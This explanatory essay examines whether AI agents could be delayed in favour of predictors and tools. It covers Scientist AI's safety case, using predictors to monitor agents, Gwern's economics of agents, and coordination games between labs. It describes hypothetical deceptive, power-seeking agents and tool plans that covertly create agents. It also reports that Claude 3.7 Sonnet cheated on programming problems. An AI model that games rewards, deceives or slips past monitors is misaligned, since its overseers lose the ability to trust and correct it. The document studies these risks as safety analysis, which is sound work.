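Training a model to predict does not guarantee that the result is a pure predictor. Hubinger and colleagues list several things that training might produce, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a model of the world, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. Any of these might predict text equally well during testing. A pure predictor gives its best prediction each time, but an agent pursuing long-run accuracy might give a worse answer now to make later questions easier or, in the extreme case, try to turn the world into computers.

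They consider it relatively unlikely that pretraining produces deceptive agents, largely because the objective is so simple, and they hope interpretability can cover the remaining risk. Pretraining does seem less likely to produce such agents than RL on long tasks, which rewards a model for making plans that succeed rather than for representing the plans a text contains. But this argument is about which outcome is simpler or more natural, and nobody has measured how often each occurs.

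### Plans that contain an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that when a tool AI must find the best plan for a goal, the best plan is almost always to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan can use only the resources of the person who controls the tool, but these include the tool itself, which is intelligent and may be able to improve itself. The plan need not state this openly. It might be a complicated project that creates an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people constantly consult the tool and always follow its recommendations.

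A commenter argued that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" places no limit on what the suggested plan does after the tool has stopped. When another commenter asked how realistic this was, he said that the claim was certainly true in a toy setup and that working out how far it generalised was a much longer project.

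Despite the word "want" in the title, the argument requires only that the tool search widely and that agents be effective, and developers who sell agents evidently believe they are. But a person still has to carry out the tool's plan, and during a delay, anyone who recognised that the plan involved running an agent would be breaking the rule by carrying it out. The danger therefore lies in plans too complex for anyone to check, such as a large program that the tool recommends running. This danger is much smaller for a system that only estimates the probability of statements people give it and doesn't search for plans.

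### People who ask for harm

None of the failures so far involves a malicious user, but an honest predictor can help such a user by giving accurate answers. A poisoner can ask whether a recipe will produce a toxin. Even if the system gives only probabilities, he can submit thousands of recipes and keep the one with the highest score. He can therefore use the system to design a recipe, even though it only evaluates the ones he submits.

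People can misuse agents as well as predictors, and agents can do some of the work for them. Someone who has only a predictor must carry out the attack himself, which is a real obstacle for a chemical weapon but a smaller one for a cyberattack, where the predictor's answer may be the finished attack code. Developers can make a predictor refuse dangerous questions, but anyone with a copy of the model can remove the refusals. Delaying agents would leave the danger of misuse roughly where it is now.

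### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

The Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues is the most developed attempt to block these routes by design, or at least the ones that start inside the system. The 2025 version handles uncertainty in a Bayesian way, by assigning a probability to each theory its world model generates and averaging the theories' predictions when it answers a question.

Suppose one theory, with probability 0.7, implies that a drug harms 1 per cent of patients, and another, with probability 0.3, implies that it harms 40 per cent. A system that used only the more probable theory would report a risk of 1 per cent. Weighting both estimates by their probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 12.7 per cent, which is a much stronger reason for caution.

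Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a more detailed version. It works in four steps.

1. Software sorts the data. It records measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts. It records nearly everything else as a communication, with its source and date, so that a sentence about future warming becomes the fact that a certain person wrote it. Whether the claim is true remains an open question for the system to estimate.
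2. Developers train a Predictor on these records. A language model estimates which words come next, while the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, such as 0.05 for rain in Montreal on a given day.
3. For harder questions, an Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor rates each of them, and the ratings contribute to the answer.
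4. A scaffold decides whether to release the answer. It asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm is if people see the answer and how likely it is if they don't. If the difference is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer.

LawZero illustrates the last step with a question about a toxin recipe. The Predictor gives the recipe a 55 per cent chance of working and gives a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 per cent, releasing the figure would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

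The first step is meant to stop the system from imitating people by having it treat a schemer's letter as evidence about the schemer rather than as a pattern to continue. This depends on the system learning what "true" means in fields where the data contain few established facts and many opinions. Bengio and colleagues say this needs empirical validation. If the system fails to learn it, its answers on a topic such as politics might again be what people tend to write.

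The main safeguard against emergent agency is a rule called consequence-invariance, which forbids rewarding or selecting a Predictor during training for what happens after somebody uses its outputs. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and events after that can enter only the data for a later training run. Developers may not even choose between saved versions by their accuracy after release. Companies would find this rule hard to follow, since they normally keep the version that customers like best. The Predictor also carries no memory between questions, which makes a long-running scheme harder to sustain.

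The system may still predict the effects of its own answers when the scaffold queries it. In the bank example, it would predict that either 0.10 or 0.98 would be accurate if published, and the scaffold would choose between them by a written rule, such as preferring the less harmful answer. Whoever writes that rule still decides the bank's fate, but an auditor can read the rule in the code.

### The safety case of July 2026

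The same paper contains what LawZero calls a safety case, an argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. "Dangerous" means that releasing its answers, even with the scaffold's checks, raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. The central theorem is

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

Before training, the possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the bound is one in a million. The bound holds at every stage of training.

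The full argument has four ingredients:

- Training does not concentrate on dangerous Predictors, so C is small.
- Dangerous Predictors are rare among those that fit equally well, so R is small.
- Training is consequence-invariant, and the scaffold chooses outputs only by explicit, audited rules.
- Nobody has rigged the data or the system's starting assumptions to produce harmful answers.

A deployment also needs a check that many individually acceptable answers do not add up to a large risk. Once C is granted, the proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the result depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small.

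Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor supervising a mental-health chatbot that could gradually damage 100 users over 100 critical turns each. To allow this harm, the Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns in the dangerous direction. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and the errors were independent, the probability of making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

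The assumption of independence looks doubtful. A Predictor that systematically underrates slow psychological harm might misjudge most of the 10,000 turns for that single reason, and the probability of one such blind spot is far higher than 10 to the power of −20,000. The paper's appendix acknowledges more generally that harmful errors can become much less rare if they line up with directions in which many Predictors vary. Consequence-invariance also has gaps. In a toy example where a number drifts left or right partly according to the forecast, the condition rules out a Predictor that steers the number towards a point on one side but allows one that steers it to the middle.

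The paper reports no experiments, leaving them to future work, and it gives requirements for the sorting software but no finished algorithm. Neither C nor R can be computed directly. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those that fit about equally well, which might refute the claim that R is small but could not confirm it. The paper also acknowledges that it only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and it leaves out misuse, honest mistakes, and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. The safety case states clearly what would have to be true, and the design is a good candidate for testing, but neither is yet evidence that a working system is safe.

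Donors fund the tests. Particle.news reported in *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic ‘Scientist AI’ as a guardrail* that the donations came to nearly $30 million, from the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. The acknowledgements in the safety case also list the Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving, among others. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the approach requires changing only the training objective and how the data is processed.

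### Supervising agents instead of replacing them

LawZero intends Scientist AI both as a substitute for agents and as a safeguard on them. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), research director Iulian Serban calls the system ideal for monitoring other developers' frontier models and blocking their harmful actions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how this might work for an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the consequences, and a separate layer permits the action only if they fall within safety limits. The paper recommends adding partly independent controls, so that the system does not depend on the Predictor alone.

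Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast, says the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI used to be that people want agents, but that Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The July paper doesn't establish this, since it excludes agents built on the Predictor from its scope.

Using a predictor to supervise agents competes to some extent with delaying them, because reliable supervision would leave less reason to wait. Supervision also makes the predictor's errors more dangerous. A doctor may notice that a risk estimate is too low, but a guardrail using the same estimate would let the action go ahead before anyone had reviewed it.

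## Why agents tend to displace tools

Removing the person who reviews each action creates a safety problem, but it is also much of what customers pay for in an agent. The delay strategy assumes that predictors and tools are useful enough for people to do without agents for a while. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essay that Olah mostly agreed with, Gwern gives two reasons to doubt this: agents are worth more to their users than tools are, and they become more intelligent.

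### Gwern's two arguments

The economic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People value outcomes more than advice. A driver wants to arrive, and directions are only a means to that.
2. A tool has to wait for a person to act on its output, while an agent produces the outcome directly.
3. As AI gets faster and more accurate, the person causes a growing share of the delays and mistakes.
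4. Therefore users will choose agents unless the agents are considerably worse.

The argument from intelligence is about how systems learn:

1. How well a system predicts depends on the data it learns from, how it spends its computation and which experiments supply new data.
2. Each of these is a choice among actions, and a system can learn to make such choices well, for instance through RL.
3. A system that makes these choices itself will usually beat one that follows fixed settings.
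4. Therefore the best agent will predict at least as well as the best tool, and probably better.

If both arguments are right, tools lose on two counts, and Gwern calls a world that relies on them a "highly unstable equilibrium".

Advanced chess, in which each player is a human with a chess program, illustrates how people come to cause more of the mistakes. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters let the programs do most of the play and chose among their suggested moves. From around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess is an easy case for programs, though, because everything relevant is on the board, whereas a doctor may know something about a patient that was never entered into the computer.

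### What human approval costs

Gwern explains the delays with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. When some steps of a process get faster, the remaining steps limit the overall gain. If a human overseer accounts for half of a trading program's reaction time, the program can become at most twice as fast while the overseer stays.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes, including 10 for a person to check and approve the result. An AI does the other 90 minutes of work 20 times faster, in 4.5 minutes. With the human check, the task now takes 14.5 minutes, about 6.9 times faster. If the AI does the checking too, also 20 times faster, the task takes 5 minutes.

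| Speed-up of the AI's own work | Time with human approval | Overall speed-up with approval | Overall speed-up without | Agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55 min | 1.8 | 2 | 1.1 times |
| 5 times | 28 min | 3.6 | 5 | 1.4 times |
| 20 times | 14.5 min | 6.9 | 20 | 2.9 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 min | 9.2 | 100 | 10.9 times |

With human approval, the overall speed-up can never exceed a factor of 10, however fast the AI becomes. Keeping the human therefore sacrifices little speed when AI is slow, but more as AI improves. Anthropic apparently expects this problem with its own products. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), the company warns investors in its prospectus that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace.

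The table overstates how much human review slows some kinds of work. A reviewer who approves other results while the AI is busy gets through one task every 10 minutes, ten times as many as before. Software that flags the risky parts might halve the checking time, which would raise the speed-up from 6.9 to 10.5. But the table assumes a single approval at the end, whereas a strict tool AI leaves every action to a person, and a long programming job can involve hundreds of commands.

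### Choosing data as a kind of action

A system that chooses its own data can learn from fewer examples. For instance, an engineer might want to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material cracks. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs roughly a thousand of them to locate the threshold to within about a degree. A system that can choose its tests needs about ten, because it can start at 500 degrees and halve the remaining range each time. Gwern cites a general result that, in toy problems, choosing the data reduces the number of examples needed for an error of ε from on the order of 1/ε to on the order of log(1/ε).

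Gwern's clearest example from AI is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its developers first trained it to predict human moves, which brought it to the level of a professional. It then played against itself, with victory as the reward, and became superhuman, partly by exploring positions that never appeared in the human games. This compares one system before and after reinforcement learning (RL), but in a game that can be simulated perfectly and has a clear winner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in general-purpose models come increasingly from post-training and extra computation. This suggests that RL improves those models too, though post-training includes more than RL.

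However, Gwern uses "action" very broadly, to include how a network selects which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep computing. Language models that only predict text already do the first, and neither affects anything outside the computer. Choosing experiments doesn't necessarily require an agent either. The engineer can ask a tool which temperature to try next and run the test herself, and running ten tests is still much cheaper than running a thousand, even if she has to approve each one.

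The advantage is harder to keep when learning takes many actions. Gwern's example is a robot arm that has to learn to grip things. A dataset of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so the system has to try its best movement, learn from the result and try again. It has to do this far too often for a person to approve each attempt. Developers could do some of this in simulation, as with AlphaGo, but a delay that banned RL would rule that out too.

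Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents cannot be worse than tools. An agent can reduce itself to a tool by taking no action except to communicate, so it matches the tool where other actions are useless and does better where they are useful. Formally, if a set A contains everything in a set T, the best member of A is at least as good as the best member of T.

The proof compares the best possible systems, but developers get whatever their training produces. Gwern narrows this gap by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it looks far enough ahead for later gains to outweigh what it loses by exploring. The comparison also leaves out the training budget. Gwern concedes that agents can be harder to build and need much more computation, so a developer with a fixed budget might get a better predictor by using all of it on prediction. The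 proof also covers only performance, and a cautious bank may prefer a system that cannot transfer money to one that can but usually doesn't.

Developers may also produce agents unintentionally. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that cheated on programming problems even though neither its engineers nor its users wanted it to. The page attributes this to training that rewards any cheating the model gets away with, so the example provides little evidence about models trained only to predict.

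### Evidence from programmers

Programming is the best place to test the economic argument, because the same people can choose between tools and agents. Cursor, which makes a code editor, offers both. Its Tab feature suggests the next piece of code for the programmer to accept, while its agents carry out longer tasks. Cursor reports that it had about 2.5 times as many Tab users as agent users in March 2025, but twice as many agent users as Tab users by early 2026.

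It is less clear that programmers finish much more software this way. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. Agents therefore increased commits a lot, but most of that increase came from agents working alongside a programmer. Adding agents that work alone raised commits by only about 17 per cent over the previous level (2.8 / 2.4).

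The gains shrank on the way to a finished product. Developers with all three kinds of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and published only 30 per cent more releases. Autocomplete by itself accounted for a 10 per cent rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to people, who still have to review the changes and manage the releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. In a one-stage version of their model with equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, output is

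Y = (½ X^(−3) + ½ H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where X is the code and H is the human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent.

A firm that runs into this limit has a strong reason to automate reviewing too, as Gwern would predict. Until firms manage that, people would lose less by giving up agents than the commit figures suggest. If developers went back to autocomplete and the estimated effects reversed, commits would halve, but releases would fall by only about 15 per cent (from 1.3 to 1.1 times the original level).

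These estimates have weaknesses. The researchers did not assign the tools at random, could judge the software's quality only indirectly, and could see little of the software that companies build for internal use, where agents may help more. In the four app marketplaces they checked, the number of new apps rose, but total use of those apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier results on agents. A randomised trial from 2025 found that agents made experienced programmers 19 per cent less productive, while other studies found gains of 35 to 40 per cent.

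### Sales and profits

Customers are buying agents. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Much of the growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). The total includes chatbots, so it is only an upper limit on what the company earns from agents. Programming seems to account for the heaviest use, since Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that business users who don't code spend less than $75 a month on average. Growth has also slowed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and, from media reports, $16.8 billion in the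 third, and raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, is nearing saturation.

Buyers' profits have changed less. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. The share of organisations scaling up agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year among those with revenue of at least $1 billion, but stayed at 22 per cent among smaller ones. Eighty per cent of respondents said that AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as the year before.

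The question about profit covers all uses of AI, and people may misjudge their own productivity. Firms may also profit from agents only after they reorganise their work. Still, 47 per cent of respondents said their organisations were scaling up chatbots, more than twice the share for agents. Agents have replaced tools for many programmers, but have hardly done so across the economy as a whole.

### Drexler's services

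Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people don't need general agents. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Some of these services develop new ones, so the collection can eventually cover any task. Drexler argues that people value an AI for what it does, so if services can do everything, general agents "offer no compelling value".

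Drexler discusses the standard worry that an agent told to cure cancer would steal resources or kidnap test subjects to do it. He would divide the job so that separate systems model cells, run experiments in particular laboratories and compare research proposals, while people decide on funding, experiments with living subjects and treatment. Laws and institutional rules already require much of this oversight, so he counts it as part of the task and not as a delay.

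He agrees with Gwern about fast decisions such as missile guidance and financial trading, where competition favours direct control by AI. But he argues that a system able to make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people usually have time to choose between them. If the task in the table took 100 days instead of 100 minutes, approval would mean waiting 14.5 days instead of 5, which hardly matters for a plan that will run for years. Similarly, he argues that people slow down AI research if they take part in every step, but not if they set its goals and monitor it from outside.

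This supports the delay strategy less than it might seem to, because by a dangerous agent Drexler means only a self-modifying, general-purpose system with open-ended goals. He accepts reinforcement learning and agents with bounded tasks, so he would accept a coding agent that fixes one fault and stops, which the delay would forbid. He also sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects people to build general agents unless somebody actively prevents it.

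Developers have since moved away from the specialised components he described in 2019, and now build both chatbots and coding agents on the same general-purpose models. Narrow scientific models fit his account better. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists can use its predictions to plan experiments they carry out themselves, so it is useful without an agent.

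### Who pays for mistakes

Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. Liability can make an agent without a human reviewer more expensive than one with a reviewer. Suppose a company saves $10 per task by dropping the reviewer, but in one task out of 400 the agent causes a $5,000 loss that the reviewer would have prevented. The expected loss is $12.50 per task, so the company should keep the reviewer if it has to pay for the losses, but it gains $10 per task by dropping the reviewer if its customers or strangers pay instead.

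Nobody yet knows who will pay for the harm agents cause. Franzen reports that, according to Anthropic, it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it and whether contractual limits on liability will hold. Anthropic also warns that insurance may not cover some liabilities. This uncertainty might make cautious buyers prefer tools even without a ban. But liability works only if human reviewers catch mistakes, which they had stopped doing in chess, and if the liable company can afford the damages. No company could pay for the kind of catastrophe that motivates the delay.

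### What people would give up by waiting

Translation, weather forecasting, predicting protein structures and helping to read medical scans don't require an agent. Neither do most chatbot requests, or writing code that a programmer reads before running. All of these uses could continue under a delay that restricted the actions available to AI systems. A delay that banned models trained with reinforcement learning would also ban today's chatbots, which would make it much harder to argue that waiting is bearable.

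Other benefits would arrive later, and the loss would be the value of having them sooner. This loss can be small where something else limits the pace. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, seven of them in clinical trials that AI cannot shorten. Agents that did the other three years of work 20 times faster would cut the total to 7.15 years. Tools with human approval, working 6.9 times faster, would cut it to about 7.43 years. The tools would provide 90 per cent of the gain, and patients would wait three or four months longer than with agents. Tools would compare much less well in software, where there may be no similar fixed delay.

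Patients who die during even a short delay would never benefit from goal-directed AI. People would also lose any benefit that depends on reacting faster than a human can approve, such as stopping an automated cyberattack within seconds. The public loses less where speed only helps one firm beat another. If every trading firm kept a person in the loop, none would fall behind, and the rest of the economy would hardly be affected. But a firm that waits alone does fall behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research.

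## "Someone will build them anyway": the coordination problem

A company that expects its rivals to build agents has little reason to wait on its own. People often turn this into an objection to any delay by saying that someone will build agents anyway. The phrase runs together three claims:

1. Someone will eventually build agents.
2. If one developer holds back, nothing changes.
3. Restraint is therefore pointless.

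People already use agents, so the first claim now concerns much more capable ones. Even if that claim is true, the second doesn't follow, because a developer that holds back can still affect when those agents arrive, who builds them and how carefully. The third doesn't follow from the second either. The delay strategy asks developers to wait together, so showing that waiting alone is futile would not refute it. Similarly, a stock of cod may recover if the whole fleet stops fishing, even though it would hardly change if one boat stopped.

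The first claim is also weaker than it sounds. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, relates it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that people will obtain every important capability a possible technology offers unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. The conjecture sets no date, so it would hold whether people built the agents next year or in sixty years, and a delay is meant to change that timing.

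### Two games

Whether developers can wait together depends on what each would gain by building anyway. Suppose two developers each choose to wait or to build. The table uses invented numbers to show one developer's payoffs in two versions of this choice.

| Outcome for one developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 4 | 4 |
| It builds and the other waits | 5 | 3 |
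| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| It waits and the other builds | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by building whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other waits, and 2 instead of 0 if the other builds. Both therefore build and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had waited. The assurance game changes one number, so that waiting is better if the other waits. Building is still better if the other builds, so "both wait" and "both build" are both Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither developer gains by changing only its own choice.

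In the assurance game, a developer's decision depends on how much it trusts the other to wait. If the other developer waits with probability p, waiting is worth 4p on average and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Waiting is therefore better when p is above two thirds. At p = 0.6, waiting is worth 2.4 and building 2.6, so a developer that would much prefer a joint delay still builds.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma model, which it identifies as central to the case for racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise argues that a race between states to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous that it is better modelled as a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. In an assurance game, it may be enough for each side to convince the other that it is waiting, whereas an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma must also penalise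 building, or increase the reward for waiting, until neither side gains by defecting.

### What would decide which game it is

Public statements don't show which game developers are in. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). An executive could sincerely say this in either game, because in both each developer prefers a world where everyone waits to one where everyone builds. The games differ in whether a developer would still build if it were certain that all the others were waiting.

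The answer depends heavily on how dangerous the developer thinks building is. In a simple game from Grace, building costs 1 unit, and a lone builder takes 10 units from the other player. If anyone builds, there is also a chance d of a catastrophe that costs each player 10 units instead. The average payoffs are:

- 0 each if both wait
- 9 − 20d for building alone
- −1 − 10d each if both build
- −10 for waiting alone, since either the catastrophe or the rival takes everything

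Grace sets d at 0.5, which gives an assurance game. With the same payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when d is below 0.45, because a player gains by building alone. It is an assurance game when d is between 0.45 and 0.9, and above 0.9 building is a mistake even against a rival who builds. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, so these boundaries are not estimates. The example still shows that an assurance game can be hard to win, because at d = 0.5 a player should wait only if the other waits with a probability above 0.8.

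Developers may also disagree about d. Suppose one believes it is 0.1 and the other believes it is 0.5. The first builds regardless of what the second does. The second, knowing this, expects −6 from building and −10 from waiting, so it builds too, even though it sees an even chance of catastrophe. Worry among most developers is therefore not enough to produce a joint delay.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Its four variables are the harm from uncontrolled AI, the capability gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage and technological uncertainty. For today's coding agents, the commercial advantage is large and few people expect a catastrophe from any single product, so withdrawing them looks like a prisoner's dilemma. The case for an assurance game is stronger for agents far more capable than today's.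 Freezing further improvement may therefore be easier to sustain than withdrawing agents already on sale.

### Ten developers instead of two

If each developer independently has a 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all comply is 86 per cent for three developers, 60 per cent for ten and 36 per cent for twenty. For twenty developers to have a 90 per cent chance of full compliance, each would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of complying.

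Trust also becomes harder to sustain as the number of developers grows. Suppose the payoffs are those of the assurance game and a single defector leaves everyone who waits with a payoff of 0. A developer should then wait only if the chance that all the others wait exceeds two thirds. If there are eight developers, each 95 per cent likely to wait, the chance that the other seven all wait is 0.70, which is enough. With nine developers it falls to 0.66, and each would do better to build.

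It is unrealistic to assume that developers decide independently, since a law can make many of them comply together, and the rest may abandon the delay if they see one defect. A single defector also matters much less if it is years behind. The important number is therefore how many developers are close enough to the frontier for the others to feel threatened.

### Racing to the Precipice

The games above treat building as a yes-or-no choice. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, instead assume that every team builds, and let each one choose how careful to be. Their model has the following parts:

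- There are n teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. The number e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

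In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. At the equilibrium safety level s, no team would gain by lowering its own level by a small amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e on average, so the gain is εse/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The loss is ε/n.
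4. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

With μ = 2 and e = 1, five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster would be 60 per cent. The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to other cases with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if teams know only their own | Risk if all capabilities are known |
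|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both increase the risk here. The risk also depends on what teams know about each other. When they know everyone's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without letting the second team win, so a close rival makes it reckless. The leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the capability gap between the top two teams and e is the level of enmity.

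There are exceptions. Adding teams makes the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Full information can also be safer than private information when μ and enmity are both low.

The teams in this model choose once and cannot make agreements, so all they learn from each other's capability is how much risk they need to take. Under an agreement, they could also use information to check whether the others were complying, so the result on information does not necessarily argue against openness during a delay. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and merging teams, and note that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

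### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask what would make companies invest in safety when their competitors might not. Applied to a delay, their condition is that a developer should wait if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where p is the chance that the other developer waits. The payoffs are a if both wait, b for waiting alone, c for building alone and d if both build (d is no longer the chance of catastrophe). Five factors make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to one of these letters:

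- High trust means a higher p.
- Shared upside means a higher a. Predictive models that sell well during the delay would help.
- Low exposure means a higher b, for example because customers stay with a company that waits alone.
- Low advantage means a lower c, for example through fines for defectors.
- Shared downside means a lower d, because developers expect a race to end badly for all of them.

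In the assurance game above, changing any one of the four payoffs by one unit in favor of delay lowers the required trust from two thirds to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust makes no difference until the payoff from building alone falls from 5 to below 4. A fine could lower it that far if developers believed they would have to pay it.

Askell and colleagues point out that companies interact repeatedly, so a company can earn trust by cooperating early and can expect retaliation if it defects. One-shot games therefore exaggerate the difficulty of coordinating, though Askell and colleagues add that very rapid AI progress would make the choice more like a one-shot game, since retaliation could come too late. Companies may also disagree about what counts as defection. This is a particular problem for a delay of agents, because companies could honestly disagree about whether a chat model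 trained with RL is an agent.

Industries sometimes manage to regulate themselves. Askell and colleagues compare the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and is generally considered more successful. They suggest this may be because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions.

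### Choosing a speed

Newer models let developers choose how fast to improve their AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", which measures how dangerous racing is. In the formulas, α is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profits, β is how strongly its rival's capability lowers them, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed of development.

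- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and keeping pace with safety indefinitely is not.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The middle range resembles the assurance game, because what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. Faster safety research favours pacing, so a delay that produced useful research would also become easier to maintain. Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm that can develop new capabilities for some time before its rival sees them can build a larger lead by defecting. A long enough lag before detection makes pacing unsustainable in part of the range where it would otherwise work.

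Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between racing and a common rule. In this model, labs pass through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A common rule sets the same share for every lab to maximise their combined payoff.

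| Case | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs under a common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

The gap arises because a lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds but keeps the whole advantage of arriving early. Gan calculates that a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger at least 33 times as much as a common rule would require.

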